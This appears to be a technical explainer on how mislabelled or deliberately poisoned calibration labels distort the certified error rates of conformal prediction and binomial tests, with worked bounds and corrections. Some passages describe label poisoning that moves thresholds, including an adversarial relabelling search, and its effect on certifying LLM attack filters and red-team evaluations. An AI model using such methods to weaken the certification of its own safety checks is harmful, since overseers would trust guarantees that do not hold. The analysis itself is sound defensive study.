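# Noisy and Poisoned Calibration Labels and the Reliability of Certified Error Rates

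## What does a certified error rate promise, and what part do the calibration labels play?

A certified error rate is an upper limit on how often a machine-learning system will err. A statistical procedure guarantees this limit as long as a few stated assumptions hold. Developers compute the limit from a calibration set, which consists of hundreds or thousands of examples that they kept out of training and whose right answers they know or believe they know. Medical imaging is a typical use. Developers of language models now apply the same methods to filters for malicious prompts and to records that a model extracts from documents.

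The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works. The calculation is the same for a large neural network and a crude rule of thumb, because it uses only their results on the calibration examples. Those results depend on the labels. If someone mislabeled a malignant growth as "benign", a model that correctly answers "malignant" counts as wrong, and that false error enters the calculation of the certified error rate.

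The best-known method is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. Most users today rely on the split version, introduced in 2002, which uses one dataset to train the model and another to set the threshold.

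### Split conformal prediction by hand

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes down to five steps:

1. Take a trained model and leave it unchanged from here on.
2. Choose a score, a number for how badly a label fits the model's prediction for an input. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label.
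3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its recorded label, and rank the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Read off the threshold, which is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and admit to the prediction set each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

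Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign, atypical and malignant, and nine calibration photographs have scores of 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.21, 0.28, 0.35, 0.47, 0.70 and 0.90. With α = 20%, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. For a new photograph, the model gives probabilities of 0.55 for benign, 0.32 for atypical and 0.13 for malignant. The corresponding scores are 0.45, 0.68 and 0.87, so the prediction set contains benign and atypical.

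The proof that such sets contain the true label at least 80% of the time assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. The new photograph's score for its true label is unknown, but if there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine calibration scores. It is at or below the eighth-lowest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of the ten, so the coverage is 8/10.

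In general, coverage without ties is k/(n+1), where k is the rank from step 4. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this coverage is never below 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise it. But a very small calibration set can make the prediction sets uninformative. With nine examples and α = 5%, the threshold would have to be the tenth-smallest of nine scores, so it becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every label. A developer needs at least 19 examples for a finite threshold at that α.

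One of the nine calibration scores lies above the threshold, so the observed error rate is 11%, but the guarantee is only for 20%. The difference allows for the small sample. In the textbook's version of the rule, the observed error rate must not exceed α − (1−α)/n, which is 11% when α is 20% and n is 9.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change between calibration and use. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal prediction to Australian electricity data, where coverage dropped far below its 90% target over a long stretch of time. The paper also proves an upper bound on the loss of coverage. For each calibration example, the bound uses the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after that example is swapped with the new one. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between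 the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.) The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these distances divided by n+1, where n is the number of calibration examples. Under exchangeability each distance is zero. The distances can be above zero if the calibration labels contain mistakes and the new example counts with its true label.

### What the percentage averages over

The 80% is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. The prediction sets always contain the right label for the larger group and never for the smaller, yet overall coverage is the promised 90%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a milder example, in which a 5% error rate is made up of 10% for men and 0% for women, and notes that both could be unhappy with the figure. It also proves that when inputs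 vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage for each possible input without making the sets uselessly large.

Setting a separate threshold for each group or class restores the guarantee within each one, but every group or class then needs enough calibration examples of its own. When thresholds are set by class, a wrong label both gives the example a wrong score and puts it in the wrong class's calibration set.

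The percentage is also an average over calibration sets. A hospital calibrates once and then uses that one threshold, whose true coverage may be above or below the target. Vovk worked out how this coverage varies when the examples are independent draws. If each calibration score is replaced by its percentile in the whole population of scores, and there are no ties, the percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold's true coverage is the k-th smallest of these percentiles, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k.

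For the nine photographs the parameters are 8 and 2. The mean is 80%, but the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and there is a 7% chance that the true coverage of the realised threshold is under 60%. At α = 10% the standard deviation is about 3 points for n = 100 and 0.95 points for n = 1,000. A developer with 100 examples who aims at 90% should expect true coverage between 84% and 96%. With 1,000 examples the range is typically 88% to 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000.

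A developer who wants assurance about the specific threshold in use can set a stricter target. Let δ be the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. Vovk's simplest rule is to run the procedure at α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) instead of α. With 1,000 examples, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the target is 6.1%. The exact binomial version of his calculation is less conservative and allows a target of roughly 8.5%.

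### Limits on a loss

A prediction set either contains the true label or misses it, but many errors come in degrees. A model that outlines a tumour may miss a few pixels of it or half. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum, B, and never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Let λ be the setting that controls caution and R̂(λ) the average loss on the calibration set at that setting. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

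n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The second term comes from treating the loss on the new example as the worst possible. This keeps the expected loss on that example at or below α.

The proof is similar to the earlier one. Someone who could see all n+1 losses could choose the least cautious setting that keeps their average at or below α. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The formula's λ is at least as cautious, and more caution cannot raise the loss, so the bound still holds. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. For the nine photographs, it gives (1 + 1)/10 = 20%.

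The same paper includes a trial on images of gut polyps, with a target of at most 10% missed pixels. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average share of missed pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. A pixel counted as missed if it was inside the recorded outline of the polyp but the prediction left it out.

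Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without the condition that caution never raises the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts, showing that the condition makes the algorithm stable and that stability controls the risk. The guarantee can therefore also cover losses that violate the condition, if the algorithm is stable for some other reason.

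An expected loss is still an average over calibration sets. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk of the chosen setting is at most α. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk for each λ, then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and every more cautious one. For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest such bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss observed on n calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and δ = 10%, this adds 3.4 percentage points, so a 10% limit requires an observed loss under 6.6%. Bates and colleagues give this bound only as an illustration. They recommend tighter ones, and say to always use the exact binomial bound when losses are either 0 or 1.

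*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies high-probability control to language models that extract names, fill in records, classify texts and answer questions. The system abstains whenever a reliability measure falls below a threshold set by calibration. Some models make too many errors for any threshold to help much. If a model's error rate before abstaining, μ, is above the target α, any valid method has to abstain on at least (μ−α)/(1−α) of inputs, provided that an output can be wholly wrong. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from news text had an error rate of 24%, so a 10% target meant abstaining on at least 15.6% of inputs. A developer can learn μ only by comparing outputs with labels, so even a finding that certification is out of reach depends on the labels.

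### The exact binomial test

Often a developer has a finished system with nothing to tune. The developer runs it on n independent cases, and someone marks each output as a pass or a fail. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. The chance of 298 in a row would be just over 5%. So the developer needs at least 299 cases, with no failures, to claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

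Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general form in 1934. Their upper limit is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 5%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, explains that the bound is called "exact" because the smallest probability with which it covers the true rate equals the stated confidence, without any large-sample approximation.

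Recent work on language models uses the test in this form. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) certifies how reliably a model reads long streams of events. An input of 262,140 tokens passes only if the model reads every event in it correctly. The researchers fixed the random seeds for all inputs before the run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the bound to safety benchmarks, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The table combines figures from both papers.

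| Cases marked | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.997% |
| 299 | 1 | 1.58% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.999% |
| 520 | 0 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0 | 0.14% |

The first two rows differ by a single mark. If the person marking overlooks the one failure among 299 cases, the system receives a certificate of "below 1%" when correct marks would support only "below 1.58%". The bound in the first row is only 0.003 percentage points below 1%, and the developer must mark 174 more cases to tolerate one failure at the same limit.

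Correct labels do not help when the sample is too small to detect the harm rate. According to the calculation in the red-team paper, a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark. That result would support an upper limit of about 1% on the harm rate, but not a lower one.

Vovk pointed out that this test closely resembles conformal prediction with a fixed calibration set. Both bounds come from the same binomial formula. The developer counts the errors of a finished system in the test, whereas in conformal prediction the target determines in advance how many calibration scores may lie above the threshold.

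### Training labels, calibration labels and test labels

A certification project uses labels for three purposes and has to keep them separate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows the usual arrangement. The task is to find a good instruction for a language model that screens prompts for attacks. One part of the labelled data is used to generate candidate instructions, a second to select among them and certify the result, and a third only for the final evaluation. The certificate is a Clopper-Pearson limit on the share of attacks that the filter misses, computed from the examples labelled malicious in the second part. An attack mislabelled "benign" is therefore left out of the count, whether or not the filter caught it.

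Mistakes in the training labels do not invalidate the guarantee. The proof by ranking treats the score as a fixed function, regardless of how it was built, so the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues lets the developer use the training data in any way to build it. Bates and colleagues note that the training data may even come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration and test data come from the same one. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction sets are then random selections of labels, large enough to reach the target coverage but useless. Bad training labels therefore make the sets larger, which the user can see.

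Mistakes in the calibration labels have the opposite effect, however good the model is. In the example with nine photographs, the threshold was 0.70 and the prediction set contained "benign" and "atypical".

- Suppose that the photograph with the score 0.28 carries a wrong label, one that the model thinks very unlikely, so that its score becomes 0.95. The eighth-smallest score is now 0.90, and the set for the new photograph grows to all three labels.
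- Suppose instead that the model was badly wrong about the photograph with the score 0.90, and that whoever labelled it made the same mistake as the model. Its score falls to 0.12, the threshold drops to 0.47, and the set shrinks to benign alone.

The model and the new photograph are the same in both cases. In the second case, the developer still reports an error rate of at most 20%, and the output shows no sign of the problem.

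*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) considers calibration data in which a small fraction comes from a different distribution than the rest. Calibration examples are still exchangeable with future examples that have the same contamination, so the coverage guarantee holds for those, but it need not hold for clean examples. When the labels are contaminated, the prediction sets contain, at the promised rate, the label that the same faulty process would have recorded. They may contain the clean label, which the guarantee is meant to cover, more or less often than that.

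A final check on test labels can mislead if the same people labelled the test set in the same way. The observed coverage will then match the target because the calibration and test labels share the same mistakes. Test labels from a better source are needed to reveal a problem in the calibration labels.

Reusing calibration labels can invalidate the guarantee even when the labels are correct. The textbook gives the example of a developer who computes a prediction set from each of two models and keeps the model with the lower error on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer holds for the chosen set, because the calibration examples helped to pick the model and the new example did not. Methods that use the same labels for selection and certification have to account for this reuse in their bounds.

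Calibration labels go wrong in three ways, and *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) mentions examples of each. The first is accident, as when a sensor misreads or somebody mistypes an entry, and the recorded label differs from a clean label that nobody disputes. The second is disagreement, as when two doctors reach different diagnoses from the same image, and it is unclear which label the guarantee should be about. The third is attack, or label poisoning, in which someone deliberately changes recorded labels to move the threshold or the certificate.

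## How much can a given share of wrong labels change the true error rate?

Suppose a developer knows only that a share ε of the labels in a calibration set is wrong. How far the true error rate can exceed its target depends on which examples are mislabeled. With a target of 1% and 5% wrong labels, the true error rate can reach about 1.05% if every example is equally likely to be mislabeled, and 6% if the wrong labels all fall on examples that the model gets wrong.

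### Hidden errors and false errors

Both figures come from a simple count. The guarantee still holds for the label that the faulty process would have recorded for the new example, so the prediction set misses that recorded label with probability at most α. The developer, however, wants to know how often the set misses the clean label. Call this true error rate e. It differs from the recorded error rate for two reasons:

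- In a hidden error, the set misses the clean label but contains the recorded one. Let a be the probability of this.
- In a false error, the set contains the clean label but misses the recorded one. Let b be the probability of this.

Adding the hidden errors and subtracting the false ones gives

e ≤ α + a − b.

For a large calibration set without ties, the two sides are nearly equal. Only hidden errors can raise the true error rate above the target.

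A hidden error requires a wrong label, so a is at most ε and the true error rate is at most α + ε. This total-variation bound holds whenever the distributions of clean and recorded examples are within a total variation distance of ε, which is always the case when a share ε of the labels is wrong.

Now suppose that no example has more than a probability ε of receiving a wrong label, whatever its score. Wrong labels then hide at most a share ε of the model's errors, so a is at most εe. Substituting this gives e ≤ α + εe, and therefore

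e ≤ α/(1−ε).

Statisticians call this setting Huber contamination, after Peter Huber. In 1964 he studied data in which each observation comes from the intended distribution with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise. The probability of a wrong label may vary between examples, up to ε, and the wrong labels may be as harmful as possible.

Barber and colleagues prove the same limit for independent examples even when the contamination differs from one calibration example to the next. The nine photographs from the previous section, where α was 20% and the threshold was the eighth-lowest score, illustrate their argument. Suppose two of the nine, picked without regard to their scores, have wrong labels. The set misses the new photograph's clean label only if at most one calibration score is as high as the new one. Then at most one of the seven clean calibration scores is as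 high, so the new score is among the top two of eight. The chance of that is 2/8, or 25%. Averaging such fractions over the random number of clean examples gives at most α/(1−ε).

The general theorem of Barber and colleagues gives a looser additive bound than the count above. When a calibration example and the new one are independent and their distributions are a distance d apart, swapping them can change the distribution of the whole sequence by up to 2d − d². The resulting limit is about α + 2ε. The factor of 2 is unnecessary here because all calibration labels come from the same faulty process.

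### A case that reaches the higher limit

If a model is confidently wrong on 6% of a large population of photographs, and someone relabels five in six of these with the model's answer, then 5% of all labels are wrong (ε = 5%). The recorded labels now differ from the model's answers on only 1% of photographs. With α = 1%, the threshold falls to the level of the scores that the model gets when it is right, ignoring the small correction for sample size. The prediction sets then miss the clean label on the full 6%, which is α + ε.

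The Huber formula also gives 1%/(1 − 5/6) = 6% if the developer enters 5/6, the chance that one of the model's errors was mislabelled. The overall share of wrong labels, 5%, was the wrong number to enter. If the person relabels every error of some recognisable type, the highest individual risk of mislabelling is 1 and the Huber formula gives no limit, while the total-variation bound is still 6%. Barber and colleagues point out that the Huber formula can give no limit even when the total variation distance is arbitrarily small.

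Einbinder and colleagues searched for the worst possible label noise in an experiment with ten synthetic classes and 5,000 calibration examples. Of the examples scoring above the current threshold, their algorithm relabelled the one whose score would fall the most. It then recomputed the threshold and repeated the process until 5% of the labels were wrong. Coverage fell from the 90% target to about 85%, as the total-variation bound predicts. A simpler rule, which replaced the labels of misclassified examples with the model's predicted class, lowered coverage by the same amount when the score was one minus the model's probability. With a different score, it lowered coverage to about 87%.

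### Which labels are wrong matters more than how many

The table gives both limits on the true error rate.

| Error target α | Share of wrong labels ε | Limit if no example's risk exceeds ε | Limit if the wrong labels can fall anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.10% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 10.53% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.01% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.05% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.101% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.105% | 5.1% |

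At α = 1%, raising the share of wrong labels from 1% to 5% raises the Huber limit by only 0.04 percentage points. If the share stays at 1% but the wrong labels can fall on the model's mistakes, the limit rises by a full percentage point. The gap between the two limits widens as the target gets stricter, because the Huber limit is proportional to α, while the second limit adds the same ε to every target. At α = 0.1% and ε = 5%, the true error rate could be 5.1%, which is 51 times the target.

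An overall noise rate is therefore a poor summary of label quality for certification. A developer needs to know how often the recorded label agrees with the model when the model is wrong. If wrong labels hide half of the model's errors, the true error rate can be twice the target, even if almost every label in the dataset is right. This can happen without malice when the labellers and the model find the same images difficult.

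The same counting argument applies to the exact binomial test. For the system that passed all 299 of its cases, the upper limit of 0.997% applies to the rate of recorded failures. If the person marking overlooks each true failure with a probability of at most 5%, the limit on true failures is 0.997%/0.95, or 1.05%. If we know only that up to 5% of the marks are wrong, the limit is 6.0%. For conformal risk control with a loss between 0 and B, the corresponding limits on the expected loss are α/(1−ε) and α + εB.

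### A bound in both directions

The limits so far assume the worst about the wrong labels. Clarkson and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the scores that these labels actually get. In their mixture of clean and contaminated examples, ε is the contaminated share. For a threshold q, let F(q) be the share of clean examples with scores up to q, and W(q) the same share for the contaminating distribution. If q̃ is the threshold computed from the mixture and E is the average over calibration sets, then, without ties,

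1 − α − ε·E[W(q̃) − F(q̃)] ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1) − ε·E[W(q̃) − F(q̃)].

The difference in brackets is how much more often the threshold admits a wrong label than a clean one. If wrong labels tend to have higher scores, as usually happens with random mistakes, the difference is negative and coverage stays at or above the target. If they tend to have lower scores, coverage can fall below the target. The two sides of the bound are only 1/(n+1) apart, so in a large calibration set this difference determines the coverage almost exactly.

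The proof, like the count of hidden errors, starts from the guaranteed coverage of a new example drawn from the contaminated mixture. Splitting this coverage into its clean and contaminated parts and rearranging gives the result for a clean example.

A developer who cannot tell the wrong labels from the right ones does not know W, so Clarkson and colleagues also give a version that replaces the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance d, the largest gap between W and F at any score. Coverage then loses at most εd. This bound can be far too pessimistic for strict targets, because the largest gap may occur at scores far from the threshold. With α = 1%, ε = 5% and d = 40%, the bound on the loss is 2 percentage points, whereas the Huber limit is only 0.05 points.

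The first version also gives the Huber limit. In the worst case, the threshold admits every wrong label, so W(q̃) = 1. The difference in brackets is then the true error rate, and the lower bound becomes e ≤ α + εe, as before. Evenly spread mistakes do so little harm at strict targets because a threshold that already admits 99% of the clean labels cannot admit wrong ones much more often.

All of this requires the unaltered examples to look like the clean population. In the case with the relabelled photographs, the unaltered examples lack most of the model's errors, so the lemma with ε = 5% does not apply and the total-variation bound applies instead.

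### Some score suffers from any noise

A developer cannot avoid the problem by showing that the noise is of a harmless type unless the score is also known. For any noise that changes the distribution of the labels, Einbinder and colleagues construct a score for which calibration on the recorded labels gives lower coverage than calibration on the clean ones.

The construction collects the labels that are more common in the records than in reality. These get a score of 0 and all others a score of 1. Suppose that 88% of lesions are benign, but that the records call 92% benign because someone has mislabelled some malignant ones. "Benign" then scores 0 for every photograph and "malignant" scores 1. With α = 10% and a large calibration set, the results are as follows:

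- With clean labels, only 88% of the scores are 0. The threshold has to be 1, and every prediction set contains both labels.
- With recorded labels, 92% of the scores are 0. The threshold is 0, and every prediction set contains only "benign". Coverage is 88%, below the promised 90%, and the sets miss every malignant lesion.

Nobody would choose a score that ignores the photograph, but the proposition shows that no property of the noise alone can guarantee coverage. Any guarantee needs a condition on how the score relates to the noise.

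The proposition is also weaker than it may sound, because it compares noisy calibration with clean calibration, whose coverage can exceed the target, as it does in this example. A small change in the label frequencies may therefore reduce coverage without taking it below 1−α, and Einbinder and colleagues remark that the noise must be large enough to take it below that level. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), the longer journal version, however, adds that for any given score that meets certain conditions, some adversarial noise invalidates the coverage.

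### When prediction sets become useless

False errors have the opposite effect. If the wrong labels have very high scores, they raise the threshold, and the true error rate falls below the target. Under Huber contamination it can fall as low as (α−ε)/(1−ε), which is 5.3% for α = 10% and ε = 5%. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are larger than the target requires.

Once the share of wrong labels, ε, reaches α, the threshold may no longer be useful. The calibration rule leaves only a share α of the scores above the threshold, and wrong labels with extreme scores can fill all of those places, so the threshold itself has to be one of the extreme scores. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 1%, ten such labels are enough.

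When a model predicts a number and the score is the distance between the prediction and the label, the threshold can become arbitrarily large because the distance has no upper limit. When the score is one minus the model's probability for a label, the threshold can rise to almost 1, and the prediction set then contains nearly every label. In both cases the claim "the error rate is at most 1%" is true, but the prediction sets are too large for it to be useful.

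Correct outputs marked as errors affect binomial tests too. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of a perfect system's outputs, a large test will show a failure rate of about 5%. The developer then cannot certify a rate below 1%, however many cases the test includes.

### Why more data does not repair the intervals

In *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) show how much larger prediction sets get before they break down, for models that predict a number. The prediction interval extends above and below the model's prediction by the threshold, so its length is twice the threshold. They compare this length with that of an ideal interval computed from unlimited clean data.

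Their bound has a part for training and a part for calibration. Let n₁ be the number of training examples and ε₁ the share of them that is contaminated. Apart from the model's ordinary estimation error on clean data, the difference in length is at most of the order

L(ε₁ + 1/√n₁) + (ε + 1/√n)/((1−ε)r).

L measures how sensitive the model is to its training data. Replacing k of the n₁ training examples changes each prediction by at most Lk/n₁. The quantity r is the lowest density of clean scores in the region where the threshold can lie. If few examples have scores in that region, r is small, and a slight change in rank moves the threshold a long way. The bound requires ε < α and holds with high probability for any contaminating distributions.

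The terms with n and n₁ shrink as the datasets grow, but the terms with ε and ε₁ remain. More calibration examples from the same source bring the threshold closer to the corresponding percentile of the contaminated scores, which is the wrong target. They make the threshold more precise but don't correct the error caused by the wrong labels.

In the detailed version of the bound, with α = 10% and a 5% chance that the calibration part of the bound fails, the contamination term exceeds the main sampling term beyond about 900 calibration examples if ε is 5%, and beyond about 23,000 if ε is 1%. Past that point, spending money on checking labels is likely to help more than spending it on collecting them.

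Clarkson and colleagues showed earlier that the average threshold shifts by at most ε times the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, times a factor that depends on n and α. (The Wasserstein distance is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.) Zhang and colleagues note that this distance can be infinite and that the factor grows like √n, so the bound gets looser with more data.

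They also prove a lower bound, which shows that the rate is not just the result of a loose proof. The bound is for a simple problem in which every label is an unknown constant plus random noise. Whatever method a developer uses to estimate the constant, there are cases in which the length is wrong by at least a fixed multiple of L(ε₁ + 1/√n₁) + (ε + 1/√n)/r, with a probability that does not shrink as the datasets grow. Here L and r stand for the matching quantities in this problem. The result applies only to standard split conformal prediction with the distance score, so it leaves open whether a different calibration step would do better.

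For calibration errors alone, Zhang and colleagues calculate the worst case exactly. The contaminated threshold must lie between two percentiles of the clean scores,

(1−α−ε)/(1−ε) and (1−α)/(1−ε).

For α = 10% and ε = 5%, a threshold that should be at the 90th percentile can be anywhere from the 89.5th to the 94.7th. If the model's errors follow a standard normal distribution, the interval is 3.29 units long with clean labels, and wrong labels can shorten it to 3.24 or lengthen it to 3.88. It is shortest when every wrong label equals the model's prediction and longest when every wrong label is far from it. At ε = 9%, the longest possible interval is 5.09 units. At ε = 10%, the longest is infinite, while the shortest is still about 3.19 units.

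Less extreme contamination usually does less harm. Zhang and colleagues added four types of contamination, including shifted values and heavy-tailed noise, to real datasets. On a dataset of shellfish measurements, the intervals changed less than in their reference case with extreme scores for most values of ε below α. For several types, the change still increased sharply as ε approached α.

### Corrected targets

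A developer who knows ε can restore the guarantee by calibrating at a stricter target, α′. The right one depends on which limit applies.

Under Huber contamination at rate ε, calibrating to a target error rate α′ gives a true error rate of at most α′/(1−ε), so setting α′ = α(1−ε) keeps the true rate at or below α. For α = 1% and ε = 5%, the corrected target is 0.95%, and the smallest calibration set that allows a finite threshold grows from 99 examples to 105. Zhang and colleagues show that for any larger target, some pair of clean and contaminating distributions makes coverage fall below 1−α when the calibration set is large.

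If the wrong labels can fall anywhere, the true error rate can reach α′ + ε. Keeping it at or below α requires a corrected target of α′ = α − ε. For α = 10% and ε = 5%, the corrected target is 5%, which needs at least 19 calibration examples instead of 9.

The 2022 text by Einbinder and colleagues misprints the correction as α′ = α + εn/(n+1), where the plus sign should be a minus. The journal version doubles the second term, in line with the swapping argument of Barber and colleagues, but keeps the plus, so a developer could easily copy the mistake. A higher target lowers the threshold and shrinks the prediction sets, but protection against hidden errors requires larger sets. With α = 10%, ε = 5% and a large calibration set, the printed formulas give targets of about 15% and 20%, and the true error rates could then reach 20% and 25%.

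With the sign corrected, the doubling in the journal's formula reduces the target to almost zero in this example, and no calibration set, however large, would give a finite threshold. The direct count of hidden errors allows a target of 5%.

When ε is at least α, the total-variation correction leaves no positive target. Of the six combinations in the table, only the two with α = 10% have one. No other calculation on the same labels can solve this problem. Even if the labels agree perfectly with the model, the model may be perfect, or it may be wrong on a share ε of examples whose labels match its wrong answers, and the data would be identical in both cases. The developer then needs either better labels or evidence that the wrong labels are not concentrated on the model's mistakes.

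The correction also depends on the total variation distance, which Einbinder and colleagues warn is difficult to estimate without clean labels and can be misleadingly large. Their example is a normally distributed quantity measured with normally distributed noise. As the spread of the true values shrinks towards zero, the distance approaches its maximum of 1 even though the noise has not changed, and a correction that large leaves no useful guarantee, whatever the target.

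Even when a corrected target exists, using it makes useless prediction sets more likely. They can occur once the share of wrong labels reaches the target in use, and the correction lowers that target. For α = 10%, the uncorrected target is reached at ε = 10%. Using α′ = α(1−ε) lowers that point only slightly, to ε = α/(1+α), or 9.1%, but using α′ = α − ε lowers it to ε = α/2, or 5%. A developer who aims for a 10% error rate and has 5% wrong labels therefore faces a tradeoff, since hidden errors could raise the true error rate to 15% without the second correction, while wrong labels that happen to have extreme scores could make the threshold infinite with it.

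## When does accidental mislabelling make a certificate too cautious, and when too lenient?

Accidental labelling mistakes usually make a certificate too cautious. A good model gets most examples right, so most random mistakes fall on examples where the model was right. They make correct answers look wrong more often than they hide real errors, so the true error rate ends up below its target. The certificate becomes too lenient when the labelling mistakes match the model's own, for example when annotators tend to accept the model's suggested answer.

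### How often evaluation labels are wrong

Experts who recheck evaluation data can find many faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks (collections of questions with reference answers). The physicists traced 308 apparent model errors to their causes. The question or reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, for example because a necessary assumption was missing, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in another 95. Only 19 cases, or 6%, were real model mistakes.

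One rejected answer gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. The grading program compared how the two expressions were written and gave no credit.

The figure of 6% partly reflects how the team chose its cases. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading model, as wrong. Such a model seldom gets a sound question wrong every time, so the reviewed questions were more likely to be faulty. The share of all questions with a known fault is still large, as the table shows. The table's figures for photographs come from Einbinder and colleagues.

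| Labels | Checked against | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs, one annotator | Majority vote of about 50 annotators | About 5% |
| CIFAR-100N photographs, 20 broad classes | Clean labels | 25% |
| CIFAR-100N photographs, 100 narrow classes | Clean labels | 40% |
| PHYBench, 100 physics questions | Physicists' review | At least 13% |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 202 questions | Physicists' review | At least 43% |
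| CMT-Benchmark, 50 questions on condensed matter | Physicists' review | 60% |

Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research lab FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong.

Testing a model sometimes reveals mistakes in the labels. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer was correct in all these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

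### Better models make label errors matter more

Suppose a system fails on 1% of cases and a labeller mislabels 2% of its outputs at random. Among 10,000 cases, the labeller correctly records 98 of the 100 real failures, but also records 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs as failures. The record therefore shows 296 failures, about two thirds of which are labelling mistakes.

If 2% of marks are wrong, labelling mistakes make up 16% of recorded failures when the system truly fails on 10% of cases, and 95% when it fails on 0.1%. The share rises because improving the system reduces real failures but not labelling mistakes. Labels that were good enough to compare mediocre models may therefore be useless for certifying a very good one.

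In general, let r be the true error rate and η the chance that a mark is flipped from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Real errors that stay on the record contribute r(1−η), and correct outputs with a wrong mark contribute (1−r)η. Adding the two gives

observed error = r + η(1−2r).

The second term is the rate of false errors minus the rate of hidden ones. It is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time, so random flips make the system look worse than it is.

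### Why random mistakes raise the threshold

The same imbalance affects the scores in conformal prediction. When the model is confident and right, a random labelling mistake replaces a low score with a high one. This can raise the threshold, as it did for the nine photographs in the first section.

Einbinder and colleagues state that the coverage of clean labels is at least 1−α if, for every threshold t, recorded labels score at or below t no more often than clean labels do. Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance.

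If the threshold is computed from the recorded labels, the ordinary guarantee is that a new example's recorded label scores at or below that threshold with probability at least 1−α. The clean label scores at or below it at least as often, so the prediction set contains the clean label with probability at least 1−α.

The theorem also limits how cautious the certificate can be. If the two probabilities differ by at most u at every threshold, and there are no ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1) + u.

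A developer who has only the recorded labels cannot check stochastic dominance, because the clean scores are unknown. Einbinder and colleagues therefore looked for conditions on the noise and the model that imply dominance or lead directly to the same guarantee.

### Conditions for classes

For classification, their result requires two things:

- The noise makes the classes more equally likely without changing their order. For every input, the probability of each recorded class is at least as close to 1/K as the probability of the clean class, where K is the number of classes, and the ranking of the classes stays the same.
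- The prediction set contains the most probable labels for the input, so that no label outside the set is more probable than one inside it.

This kind of noise moves probability from the likely classes, which are inside the set, to unlikely ones outside it. The set then contains the recorded label less often than the clean label.

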